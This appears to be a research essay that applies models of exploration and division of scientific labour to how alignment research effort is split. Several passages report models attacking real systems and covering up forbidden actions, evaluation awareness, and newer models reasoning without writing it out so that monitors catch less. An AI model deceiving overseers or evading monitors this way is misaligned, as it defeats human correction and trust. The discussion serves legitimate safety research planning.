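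Hill and Stein tested whether quality is lower for important proteins because those proteins are harder to study. They looked at publicly funded structural genomics groups, which aim to determine a wide variety of structures and publish only about 20% of them in journals. If difficulty were the explanation, quality should decline as much for these groups as for other researchers, but it declined less. In a separate survey experiment covering several fields, researchers said they would work faster and make fewer quality checks when told that a project was very competitive. Together, these results are good evidence that competition itself lowers quality.

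Later teams eventually repaired most of the damage, but improving a structure usually means repeating the whole experiment, which costs about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion has been spent on such repairs since 1971, for roughly 19,000 to 55,000 experiments. Much of the work that looks redundant in publication records may therefore be useful correction of hasty work.

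### Independent teams and replication

In the network models, scientists who are too closely connected can agree on something false. In *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019) took 51,292 claims published in 3,363 articles, each stating that a drug raises or lowers the activity of a gene, and compared them with the results of a large program of experiments run by robots.

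Overall, the robots' results agreed with 55.6% of the claims, compared with 50.3% expected by chance. Agreement was higher for effects that the robots found consistently under different conditions. Within that group, claims from a single paper replicated 19% more often than expected, and claims with the strongest support in the literature replicated 45.5% more often. But 89% of all the claims had support from only one paper each. Repeating a finding is informative but uncommon, as one would expect if scientists get little credit for it.

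To study connections between teams, Danchev and colleagues used 2,493 claims that had support from several papers and a consistent effect in the robots' experiments. They measured how much the papers behind each claim shared authors and methods. The odds of replication were about 6.3 times as high for claims whose papers shared the fewest authors as for those whose papers shared the most. If a claim in the second group had a 50% chance of replicating, one in the first would have about an 86% chance. The odds ratio for shared methods was almost the same. Claims also replicated less often when a few authors had written many of the papers.

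Papers with shared authors agreed with each other 98.9% of the time, compared with 88.9% for papers by separate teams. Some of the extra agreement probably comes from authors repeating their own mistakes.

The findings of Danchev and colleagues are only indirect evidence for the Zollman effect, which concerns how much scientists see of one another's results. The study measured shared authors and methods, but teams with neither in common may still read all of each other's papers. Like the peptic ulcer case, the findings support having separate teams check a claim in different ways more strongly than they support restricting what those teams read.

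### Tolerant funding and the death of stars

Evans told UChicago Medicine that funders could encourage risk-taking by supporting people instead of projects, so that each scientist can balance safe work against risky work. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American funder, works this way. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared its scientists with similarly accomplished NIH grant holders. The Institute tolerates early failure and lets its scientists change direction, while the NIH grants had shorter review cycles and goals fixed in advance. The Institute's scientists produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate and moved further toward new topics.

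This is consistent with Gross and Bergstrom's argument that punishing failure makes scientists cautious. But the Institute chooses people it considers exceptional, and a statistical comparison can adjust only for differences that appear in the records. The comparison also cannot easily separate the effect of tolerating failure from the effects of the money, freedom and prestige that come with it.

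*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined how research fields changed after the early deaths of eminent life scientists. The scientists' collaborators published less in those fields, while researchers who had never worked with them published markedly more. These outsiders drew on different earlier research, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

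A star scientist's early death is unlikely to coincide with a change in the field's scientific prospects, so the study provides better evidence about cause and effect than a comparison of grant holders. It suggests that some capable people had been staying out of these fields while the star was alive. In the models of Kitcher and Strevens, anyone can join an approach, and only a low expected reward deters them. A community with established leaders may need to lower other barriers before larger rewards for unproven directions have much effect. The study does not show that the fields were better off overall after the deaths, because nobody can observe what the stars would have done had they lived.

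### AI tools and the range of topics

AI could widen the range of problems scientists study by making unfamiliar work easier, or narrow it by drawing everyone to problems that suit the tools. Fazelpour and colleagues simulated such narrowing and cite Hao and colleagues (2026) among those who have raised the concern. Hao and colleagues compared scientific papers that used AI with those that did not. Scientists who used AI published more and were cited more, but their work as a whole covered a narrower range of topics.

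A likely reason for the narrowing is that AI is most useful where data are plentiful, usually in established fields. If so, new data on neglected subjects might reverse it. The comparison also cannot show what the same scientists would have studied without AI, because they chose whether to use it.

AI also adds to the supply of ideas. *AI in Science* (Codreanu and colleagues, September 2026) surveyed 637 American and British scientists. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) says the biggest question for policymakers and science funders is how to check the coming wave of AI-generated ideas.

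Choosing well matters more when there are more ideas than anyone can test. Suppose a laboratory can test one idea and picks it using a score that correlates 0.3 with the idea's true worth. Under the formula for parallel research, choosing from 10 independent ideas gains 0.46 standard deviations over a random choice, and choosing from 1,000 gains 0.97. Doubling the score's correlation to 0.6 would raise the gain from 10 ideas to 0.92, nearly as much as a hundredfold increase in ideas. The survey measured the size of the backlog, which does not show how many different approaches it contains.

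### What the neglected approaches would have found

Whether scientists explore too little depends on what they would find if they explored more. If they mostly avoid untested pairs of chemicals, their publications could look almost the same whether one in a hundred of those pairs would lead to something valuable or only one in a million. They would be far too cautious in the first case but not in the second.

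The new pairs that scientists tested are probably better on average than the untested ones, because scientists presumably tried those they considered most promising. Published successes are also a biased sample of the pairs they tried. For the same reason, the higher citation counts of novel papers do not show what an additional novel project would yield. A funder needs that figure to apply the rule of equal marginal returns.

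Where tests are cheap, researchers could choose untested options at random. If at least one in a hundred untested pairs were valuable, 300 random tests would have about a 95% chance of finding one. Finding none would be good evidence that fewer than one in a hundred are valuable. Robots like those that checked the drug claims could run such tests on chemicals and genes. Testing whole research approaches at random would be much harder, because a team may have to develop one for years before anyone can tell whether it works, and nobody can sample approaches no one has thought of.

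## Estimating the models' quantities for alignment research

Publication records do not show what neglected approaches would have produced, in alignment research or in other fields. A funder who wanted to apply the models to alignment would need an estimate of this and of several other quantities.

| Quantity | A way to measure it | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Current effort on each approach | Count staff, money and computing time by project | Data on papers, guesses about staff |
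| Each approach's chance of working | Ask experts for probabilities and score their past predictions | Opinion |
| How fast returns fall as more people join | Give the same problem to teams of different sizes | A theoretical argument, and data from other research |
| Correlation between approaches' failures | Try several methods on the same models and count joint failures | Opinion about shared assumptions |
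| Noise and delay in feedback | Repeat tests, and retry old methods on newer models | Case histories, and nothing on models that do not exist yet |
| Cost of switching | Compare a team's output before and after it changes direction | Case histories, and data from biomedicine |
| Time left | Extrapolate AI capabilities | Data on software tasks, opinion about the rest |
| How closely researchers follow one another's results | Time how long a result takes to change other teams' plans | Case histories |

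### Who works on what

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* sorts the field into research agendas, which are groups of papers with similar methods or aims. The reviewers went through a year of alignment papers, Alignment Forum posts and Twitter, collected more than 2,000 links and kept about 700. Adding up the outputs they list under each agenda gives the following distribution for the year to November 2025.

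| Area | Outputs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping and controlling models without examining their internal workings | 222 | 29% |
| Interpretability, the study of models' internal workings | 202 | 26% |
| Evaluations | 183 | 24% |
| Theory | 65 | 8% |
| Groups of AI systems and people | 62 | 8% |
| Using AI to supervise or explain AI | 25 | 3% |
| Designs meant to be safe by construction | 13 | 2% |

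The total of 772 counts some papers more than once, because a paper can belong to several agendas.

Papers are also a poor measure of labor. Most AI companies do iterative alignment, which means adjusting a model's training until its outputs improve. Arb Research guesses that more than 500 full-time staff work on it "in some sense". That may be more than work on all other alignment research combined. Yet the two agendas that cover it directly list only 18 outputs, while sparse coding, which breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, lists 44.

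*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 full-time staff work on technical AI safety, with another 489 at organizations doing non-technical work such as policy. If the 600 include the 500 people in iterative alignment, that approach has 83% of the technical staff. If none of the 500 are included, the technical field has about 1,100 people and iterative alignment has about 45% of them. Many of these 500 people train models to be useful and safe at the same time, so one could reasonably not count them as alignment researchers at all. The share of effort going to the leading plan therefore depends more on who counts as an alignment researcher than on any error in the counting.

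The figures for smaller agendas are also rough. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry. On the review's website, *Weak-to-strong generalization* estimates that 2 to 20 staff work on training strong models with weaker supervisors. Arb Research gives no amount for iterative alignment and says only that most of the industry funds it. A proper count would need companies' accounts and records of computing time, since one experiment on a large model can cost more than a theorist's salary.

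For a funder, the most serious gap is new work. The reviewers used only public information and admit that they mostly miss work that is early-stage or hard to explain. An unproven direction is likely to be both, so people may be working privately on an approach that looks empty in the count. A commenter from AE Studio, a company whose work the review covers, also reported errors in its entry: the three listed outputs had working links but invented titles, and a listed critique did not exist. The wrong titles would not change the number of outputs, but they suggest that nobody checked the entry closely.

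### Chances of success and shared assumptions

The success function requires the probability that an approach will work, given a stated number of researchers, a deadline and a standard of success. Expert surveys are the obvious source for this probability, but a ranking of research priorities does not supply it. An expert may rank a topic highly because it is important or neglected while thinking that it will probably fail.

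The spread of experts' answers matters as well as the average. Suppose half of the experts give an approach a 50% chance of success and the other half give it 5%. The average is 27.5%, whatever the reason for the disagreement. If they disagree only about this approach, their answers reveal little about the others. But if they disagree about how hard alignment is, the pessimists will give nearly every approach a low chance, and the approaches will tend to succeed or fail together. Researchers could distinguish these cases by asking each expert about several approaches and checking whether the answers are correlated across experts.

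Writing out an approach's assumptions can show where such disagreements come from. According to *Inference-time: Steering*, the case for steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs, depends on about ten assumptions. They include that models learn roughly human concepts, that deceiving people without practice is hard for a model, and that training for wanted behavior also removes unwanted behavior. If steering needs all ten and they are independent, an expert who gives each a 95% chance should give about a 60% chance that all ten are true, while one who gives each 85% should give about 20%. Experts can differ by a factor of three about an approach while nearly agreeing about each assumption. In practice the assumptions are related, and steering could probably work even if some of them are false.

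The review gives the same list for *Inoculation prompting*, in which trainers explicitly ask for mild misbehavior during training so that the model does not learn to misbehave more generally. A false assumption could therefore defeat both methods, even though they look different. Suppose their shared assumptions have a 50% chance of being true and, if they are, each method has an independent 60% chance of working. Each method then has a 30% chance overall, and the chance that at least one works is 42%. It would be 51% if the methods were fully independent, each with a 30% chance. Adding more methods that share these assumptions could never raise the chance of at least one success above 50%, while five fully independent methods with a 30% chance each would raise it to 83%.

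This example is only illustrative, because the identical lists are the reviewers' opinion and may be a standard description they reused. Sorting agendas by the problem they address gives a different picture of how varied the field is. *Orthodox Problems* counts 24 agendas on the difficulty of specifying human values but only 6 on making systems accept correction or shutdown. Those 24 could still fail independently if they rely on different assumptions, so a count by problem cannot replace a measure of correlation. Researchers could measure correlation directly on present models by applying several methods to the same set of failures and recording which failures each method misses.

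### Returns to adding people

One argument holds that the chance of success should rise with the logarithm of effort. It starts from ignorance about how hard the problem is. Suppose an approach needs somewhere between 10 and 10,240 researcher-years of work, and the amount is equally likely to fall within each of the ten doublings in that range. Every doubling of total work then adds ten percentage points to the chance of success. After n researcher-years, the chance is

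log₂(n/10)/10,

and the next researcher-year adds about 0.144/n. It adds 0.14 percentage points after 100 researcher-years and 0.014 after 1,000, so ten times as much past work means a tenth of the return.

Returns fall more slowly here than in Kitcher's example of the twelve chemists. With his success function, the twelfth person working on a method adds 2% as much to its chance of success as the first. If the chance instead rises in proportion to log(n + 1), where n is the number of people working on the method, the twelfth adds 12% as much.

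The argument depends on the uncertainty spanning several orders of magnitude. If experts knew the amount of work to within a factor of two, nearly all the gain would come within one doubling of effort, and effort well below that level would achieve almost nothing. The argument also concerns total work over time, and ten people cannot always do in one year what one person does in ten, especially when each step depends on the last.

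Some evidence comes from research on making AI more capable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI is speeding up this research at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's summary, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR saw no strong diminishing returns. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) infers that doubling research inputs has produced somewhat more progress than he had expected. He adds that some recent progress may have occurred because the research got easier, and that a shortage of computing power could still limit progress. Neither assessment tests the logarithmic formula, and results about capabilities may not apply to alignment, where researchers have no comparable score of overall progress.

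The projects that the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded below its usual cutoff did not do clearly worse per dollar than those above it, which suggests that a funder can add many projects before quality falls noticeably. But those projects covered many topics, while the success function describes what happens when more people join the same approach.

Researchers could use teams of AI agents to measure an approach's success function directly. Chen and colleagues already score agents on how much they reduce particular kinds of bad behavior. On one such problem, researchers could run teams of 1, 5, 25 and 125 agents on the same approach, with the same computing budget for each agent, and see how the score changes with team size. The results would apply only to problems that can be scored, and they might not hold for human researchers, because agents' ideas may overlap more than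 people's do.

### Passing every test on present models

In the bandit problem, a researcher who keeps trying an option eventually learns its average payoff. In alignment research, the payoff that matters is a method's success on models stronger than present ones. Researchers can observe only a substitute, the method's test results on present models, and a method may pass every one of those tests and still fail on stronger models.

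Suppose half of the candidate methods work on present models, and 40% of those would also work on the much stronger models that researchers worry about. An untested method then has a 20% chance of working on both. Passing a perfect test on present models raises that chance to 40%. Passing a thousand more leaves it at 40%, because any method that passes the first test would also pass the rest. With an ordinary slot machine, a thousand successes in a row would raise the estimated chance of a payout from 50% to 99.9%.

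A failed test can also mislead. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question to help a person judge it. Debate relies on true claims being easier to defend than false ones when the debaters are very capable, so testing it with weak debaters could make a good method look bad. Using such tests to choose between debate and a method that works well today would then favor whichever suits current models.

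Researchers use present models as substitutes for future ones. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain why their interpretability team at Google DeepMind measures progress on what they call proxy tasks. One example is Anthropic's attempt to suppress evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. The aim was to find methods for future, highly capable models, which nobody can experiment on yet. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the best proxies available because it showed the problem severely. Evaluation awareness also makes the tests less reliable.

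Researchers could partly measure the transfer rate, which is 40% in the example, by applying a method developed on one generation of models unchanged to the next and recording whether it still works. If 80% of methods survived each new generation, and survival at one step did not affect survival at the next, 41% would survive four generations.

Such a record could start with one of the best methods found by Wen and colleagues' automated researchers, which gave no clear improvement on a production model. It could also include the practice of reading a model's written reasoning. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors that read only what a model writes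 may therefore catch less as models improve, and several methods that depend on written reasoning could weaken at the same time.

These cases do not establish a rate, because people are more likely to report a striking failure than a method that kept working. Even a complete record would provide little evidence about an unprecedented change, such as the first model able to hide bad aims from every available test, so that estimate has to come from theory or judgment.

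Delay is easier to measure. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, recalls learning little from half a year of work on sparse autoencoders, the usual tool for sparse coding, before the team tried them on proxy tasks. Asking many teams how long they worked before a result changed their plans would provide more systematic data. Proxy tasks shorten the delay mostly for experimenters, who can often find one. A theorist studying what makes an agent safe may have nothing to test for years. A field that moves people according to quick results will therefore tend to move them away from theory, whether or not the theory is promising.

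### The interpretability team's change of direction

For most of its history, Anthropic's interpretability team aimed to explain neural networks fully by dividing each model into understandable parts and working out how the parts produce its behavior. Lindsey, a member of the team, says it has shifted over the past year toward work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete explanation had proved difficult, while translating a model's internal activity into text was going better. Anthropic now runs monitors in production that are based on such tools, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

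Lindsey's reasons include more than the research results. Models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators often needed to know what had driven a model's decisions. Written reasoning was also becoming less useful, which made it more urgent to inspect models from the inside.

In the bandit problem, such a move can be explained in two ways: disappointing results lower the estimated worth of an approach, and having fewer tries left reduces the value of learning about it. Both may have contributed, but the work had also become more useful, because interpretability researchers now had real misbehavior in newer models to explain. The team also took up some new lines of basic research on how models think, so it did not stop exploring altogether.

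The DeepMind team had announced a similar change a year earlier. Nanda lists Anthropic's study of evaluation awareness among the cases that influenced his thinking, so at least one team paid close attention to the other's results. But the two teams could have reached the same decision independently, because both worked with rapidly improving models and faced much the same obstacles. To measure how closely researchers follow one another, someone could interview team leaders soon after they change plans, or compare groups that saw an unpublished result with groups that did not.

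The growth of new topics is another sign of how researchers move between approaches. Arb Research lists 17 outputs on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly in general. The reviewers call this a new agenda that quickly led to a stream of work. Its fast growth shows that many researchers noticed the finding, but we would need to know what they worked on before to tell whether they left other approaches for it. Citations could reveal some of these moves, but would not capture the private documents and conversations through which alignment researchers also share ideas.

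The shift also shows how quickly a count of effort goes out of date. In the year to November 2025, sparse coding and reverse engineering, the agendas closest to a complete explanation of models, had 77 outputs between them, while pragmatic interpretability had 3. Papers appear months after the decisions that produced them, so some of the 77 probably came from projects that their authors had since abandoned.

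Neither team's account quantifies how hard it was to switch. Each team moved over about a year and could keep many of its tools and skills, so switching was probably easier than it would be for a theorist who took up laboratory work. Myers's finding that biomedical scientists move more readily to nearby topics is consistent with this.

Even a small loss from switching options can matter when few tries remain. In the earlier example with two tries and a known option that works half the time, starting with the unknown option adds 0.083 expected successes. A researcher already working on the known option has to switch once to try the unknown one and, half the time, switch back, for an average of 1.5 switches. Exploring is then worthwhile only if the loss per switch is less than 0.083/1.5, or about 6% of a success.

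### How much time is left

The bandit problem measures time in tries. If dangerous systems are two years away, researchers whose projects take six months have four chances to learn from a result and change course, while those whose projects take a year have two.

A model's time horizon, as METR defines it, is the length of task it completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that time horizons on largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours. If the trend continues, the horizon will pass a working month (167 hours) in about nine months and a working year (2,000 hours) in about 22 months.

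The dates assume that the trend will hold, and the measurements are also uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits a January forecast that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, with Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, Cotra thought the forecast was much too low. The 95% confidence interval for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range equal to 13 months of progress at the latest rate. The November figure of 27 hours is close to the original forecast, although METR used different tasks.

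Software tasks with checkable answers are also a narrow sample of research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations models designed for them useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

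Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the trend with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. For the same models at an 80% success rate, time horizons estimated from METR's scale are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 33 is a delay of 18 months. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon is growing more slowly than the trend, which would lengthen the delay. The comparison leaves out Anthropic, which has not published similar data and may be ahead. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible.

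Anthropic gave METR access to internal evidence. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR estimated that capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's contribution to the research probably explains most of the increase. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore cannot check the estimate properly. Davidson considers the estimate a strong reason to expect full automation of AI research sooner, but only a moderate reason to expect progress to keep accelerating afterwards.

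Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think that people and organizations will set the pace at which AI changes society. In one of their examples, AI may find new drugs much faster, but clinical trials will still take years unless regulators and companies change how they test drugs. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones, and report that expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents had produced for them.

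The argument about institutions is mostly a judgment about how society works and does not yield a date. How much time slow adoption gives alignment researchers depends on where the danger would first arise. If harm requires hospitals, banks and governments to hand important decisions to AI, researchers would have years to learn from smaller failures. But an AI company can use a new model for its own research without waiting for those institutions, so methods for controlling that model would have to be ready before the company used it.

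## How much alignment effort the models give to unproven directions

Nobody has good estimates of most of these quantities for alignment research, so the calculations below use illustrative numbers to show which quantities matter most.

### A formula for the share

Suppose that at most one of two approaches can work. With as many people as it could use, the leading plan would succeed with probability a and the unproven direction with probability b. Of N interchangeable researchers, m work on the unproven direction. With the success function Kitcher used for his chemists, the community's chance of success is

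a(1 − e^(−k(N − m))) + b(1 − e^(−km)),

where k sets how quickly returns fall as people join. By the rule of equal marginal returns, the best division satisfies

ak × e^(−k(N − m)) = bk × e^(−km).

Dividing by k and taking logarithms gives ln(a/b) = k(N − 2m). The unproven direction's share is therefore

m/N = 1/2 − ln(a/b)/(2Nk),

or zero if that is negative.

If the whole community worked on the leading plan, a fraction e^(−Nk) of its potential would remain. An unproven direction should get researchers only if b/a is larger than that fraction. For the twelve chemists, Nk is 4.28 and the fraction is 1.4%, so a direction should get no researchers if the leading plan is more than about 72 times as likely to work. If Nk is 0.6, the fraction is 55%, and even a direction half as likely to work as the leading plan should get none.

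The best division of effort also depends on the shape of the success function. If the chance of success rises with the logarithm of effort, as the argument from ignorance about the problem's difficulty implies, adding a person to an approach that already has n people raises its chance of success by an amount proportional to a/n. The best shares are then proportional to a and b, whatever the size of the community.

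| How many times likelier the leading plan is | Unproven share, Nk = 0.6 | Unproven share, Nk = 4.28 | Unproven share, logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 42% | 33% |
| 10 | 0% | 23% | 9% |
| 50 | 0% | 4% | 2% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 1% |

Getting the share slightly wrong barely lowers the chance of success. If a is 50%, b is 5% and Nk is 4.28, the best division gives a 51.3% chance of success, and any unproven share between 10% and 36% gives at least 50.7%. Misjudging the unproven direction badly can do much more harm. If a field assigns nobody to it when its chance is really 25%, the chance of success is 49%, compared with a possible 67%. Assigning 42% of researchers to a direction whose chance is really 0.5% lowers the chance of success by only 3 percentage points. But this asymmetry depends on the leading plan having so many researchers that more would add little. With Nk at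 0.6, leaving out the 25% direction would not lower the chance of success, while putting 42% of researchers on the 0.5% direction would lower it from 23% to 15%.

With M equally promising unproven directions, the same derivation gives them a joint share of

M/(M + 1) × (1 − ln(a/b)/(Nk)).

If Nk is 4.28 and there are five directions, each a tenth as likely to work as the leading plan, the formula assigns them 38.5% of the researchers in total, or 7.7% each. The staff estimates for alignment put between 17% and 55% on work other than iterative alignment. Since 38.5% falls inside that range, the formula could not show whether the field explores too little even if these inputs were right.

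### When several approaches can work

The formula assumes that success by one approach rules out success by the other. Suppose instead that they succeed or fail independently and that a second success adds nothing. The community then wants to minimize the chance that both fail. Writing x for k(N − m) and y for km, the best division satisfies

a(1 − b) × e^(−x) = b(1 − a) × e^(−y).

The formula for the share keeps its form, with the ratio a/b replaced by

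[a/(1 − a)] / [b/(1 − b)].

If the leading plan has a 50% chance of success and the unproven direction 5%, the unproven share falls from 23% to 16%, because some of that direction's successes would only duplicate the leading plan's. The share now depends on the chances themselves as well as their ratio. With chances of 90% and 9%, the unproven direction gets nobody. With 5% and 0.5%, it gets 23%, since the leading plan will probably fail and duplicated success is rare. People who are optimistic about the leading plan should therefore explore less than pessimists, even if both groups think it is ten times as likely to work as the alternative.

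A shared assumption reduces the unproven approach's share further. Suppose the 50% and 5% approaches both depend on an assumption that has a 60% chance of being true, and their successes are independent if it is true. The division of effort matters only if the assumption holds. In that case, their chances of success are 83% and 8.3%, and the unproven approach gets 3% of the effort.

The answer is quite different if a safe system needs both approaches, for example one method to detect a model's bad aims and another to correct them. The chance of success is now

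ab(1 − e^(−x))(1 − e^(−y)).

Since a and b only multiply the expression, the best division is half and half whatever their values. Even a method with a one-in-a-thousand chance would get half the researchers if nothing could replace it. But with chances of 50% and 5% and Nk = 4.28, the best division succeeds only 1.9% of the time, so the community would have a strong reason to look for a substitute for the weaker method.

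### Testing before a deadline

So far, researchers choose once and never learn from what happens. Suppose now that the leading plan succeeds at a rate of 0.05 a year, which gives it a chance of 1 − e^(−0.05T) over T years. The community could instead spend the first year testing unproven directions, with a 10% chance of finding one that succeeds at a rate of 0.20. If it finds nothing, everyone returns to the leading plan with one year less. The chance of success is then

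0.1 × (1 − e^(−0.20(T − 1))) + 0.9 × (1 − e^(−0.05(T − 1))).

| Years left | Leading plan throughout | One year of testing first | Chance of finding a better direction at which testing breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.5% | 6.2% | 35% |
| 5 | 22.1% | 21.8% | 10.8% |
| 10 | 39.3% | 41.0% | 6.6% |
| 20 | 63.2% | 65.0% | 5.2% |

Testing is worthwhile only if at least about five and a half years are left. If the tests missed half of the better directions, however, the chance of finding one would fall to 5%, and testing would not be worthwhile even with 20 years left.

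Nobody knows the deadline, so the community has to plan for several possibilities. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends weighing both the probability of each timeline and how much a strategy could achieve in it. Testing loses 0.3 percentage points if the deadline is five years away and gains 1.6 if it is ten years away. If those are the only two possibilities, testing is the better choice unless the five-year deadline has a probability of at least 84%. Planning only for the most likely date could therefore lead to the wrong decision.

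The example also makes exploration unusually disruptive by stopping all other work for a year. If a tenth of the researchers could run the same tests while the rest continued with the leading plan, the chance of success with five years left would rise to 25.3%. Testing would then improve the chance of success whenever more than about 16 months remained. A short deadline is a strong argument against tests only when they need most of the field's people or computing power.

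### Covering different assumptions

In *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, Krakovna (2017) argues that safety teams should work from different assumptions, because nobody knows what advanced AI systems will look like. Some teams expect future systems to use algorithms similar to present ones, which makes experiments on present systems informative. Teams that don't expect this work more on theory. Teams also disagree about whether to specify goals directly or have a system learn them from people, and about whether a system built from many separately trained parts would be easier to make safe.

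On this view, a line of research is worthwhile if it helps cover the range of reasonable assumptions. Krakovna's example is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose theoretical work was controversial but relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring.

The share of researchers assigned to an unproven direction depends largely on how its success is correlated with that of the leading plan. In the example where the leading plan has a 50% chance of success and the unproven direction has a 5% chance, the unproven direction gets 3% of researchers if it shares a doubtful assumption with the leading plan, 16% if it is independent, and 23% if it can work only where the leading plan fails.

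But people may neglect an assumption because it is unlikely. Krakovna's 2017 list of neglected assumptions included less popular ways of training agents, such as evolution strategies, which adjust a system by trying random variations. The leading systems of 2026 are language models, so work on those methods looks less promising now than it did then. Covering every assumption somebody considers reasonable would assign researchers to some directions where the formula assigns none. Krakovna also suggests that funders could draw lots among proposals that pass a quality check, which avoids ranking the assumptions.

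### Whether researchers speed each other up

Another argument for spreading out is that the best alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that four times as many would not finish a job in about a quarter of the time. People who can lead original work tend to follow their own intuitions, which take them in different directions because there are so many possible ideas. A few collaborators might double a leader's pace, but a second leader hardly helps with the first one's program.

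Anyone who makes this argument is claiming that returns to adding people fall very quickly, which means k is large. If Nk were 20, a direction with a tenth of the leading plan's chance would get 44% of the researchers.

The same argument gives a reason to worry about deadlines. If every leader's program would succeed after exactly 30 years, starting more programs would not bring success any sooner. Some programs would probably take less time than others, though. Suppose each is certain to work eventually but takes between 10 and 50 years, with every length equally likely. The fastest of four takes 18 years on average and the fastest of nine takes 14, but none takes less than ten. Starting more programs can therefore help meet a deadline 15 years away, but not one eight years away.

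The claim is more plausible for theory than for experiments. Wen and colleagues' agents could share code and findings, and a large experimental team can divide up datasets, models and tests. A model with one value of k for the whole field would therefore assign too many people to some theoretical programs, or too few to experimental ones.

### Finding new directions

AE Studio, a software consultancy of about 150 people with experience in brain-computer interfaces, proposes pursuing many neglected approaches at once. The company thinks researchers have explored only a small fraction of the plausible approaches and may be stuck on local peaks. Its ideas include building AI systems on the mechanisms behind human empathy and using brain signals as feedback in training. To support the strategy, it calculates that if 100 neglected approaches each have an independent 1% chance of being crucial,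 the chance that at least one is crucial is 63%. With 1,000 approaches, the chance is over 99%.

The calculation leaves out the labor needed to develop the approaches. If a community with an Nk of 4.28 spreads evenly over the 100 approaches, each reaches about 4% of its potential, and the chance that any succeeds is also about 4%. That is better than the 1% chance if everyone works on one approach, but far below 63%. Reaching 63% would take roughly a hundred times as many researchers. The calculation also assumes that the approaches share no doubtful assumptions.

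AE Studio's stronger argument is that its staff have unusual skills. The share formula treats researchers as interchangeable, but someone trained in neuroscience may contribute much more to a brain-inspired approach than to the leading plan. If Nk is 0.6 and the unproven direction is half as likely to work as the leading plan, the formula assigns nobody to it. Yet a specialist who is 10% more productive on that direction than on the leading plan should work on it. If the direction is a tenth as likely to work, the specialist would have to be about five and a half times as productive. Diversifying by recruiting people from other fields is therefore easier to justify than moving experienced alignment researchers away from work they do well.

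While AE Studio asked others to submit neglected ideas, Conjecture, an AI safety company, tried to train people to produce them. *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (Conjecture, 2022) attributes the lack of variety partly to mentorship, since newcomers who learn from established researchers also adopt their ways of seeing the problem. To produce researchers with radically different agendas, Conjecture's Refine program paid five people for three months to develop their own ideas with feedback from a generalist mentor.

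None of the five met it, according to Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022). Two were pursuing their own ideas, but these were not radically different from established approaches. One was still developing an idea, one had found a neglected way to help build the field, and one felt they needed more training. The organizers had advertised mostly through websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, communities already close to alignment research, so the applicants were alike in many ways. The organizers also thought they could have selected and taught people better.

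Refine is weak evidence that such programs cannot work. If each participant had a 45% chance of developing a radically different agenda, a group of five would still produce none about 5% of the time. The program does suggest that new directions take a lot of effort to find. The share formula omits this effort because it starts with a list of approaches.

How much effort a community should put into finding new directions depends on how promising those directions are. With the leading plan at 50%, each unproven direction at 5% and Nk at 4.28, the first unproven direction raises the chance of success by 2 percentage points and the sixth by only 0.2. Once a field has several unlikely directions, finding one better direction helps more than finding several more unlikely ones. A single direction with a 25% chance would raise the community's chance of success from 49% to 67%, while five directions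 at 5% would raise it only to 53%.

Conjecture also came to doubt the goal of training researchers to look for new directions. Such training leaves the next generation to work out what would solve alignment, which makes more sense when there is plenty of time. Conjecture had its own ideas about how to tackle that question, so it stopped planning new groups and worked on its ideas instead.

### Concentrating when time is short

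The interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind made a similar choice when they moved toward work with more immediate uses. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* adds that the DeepMind team picks problems where it has a comparative advantage. If other groups have an advantage elsewhere, the team could explore less without the whole field exploring less. But every group may find its advantage in the same kind of work, since most of them have similar models, tools and training.

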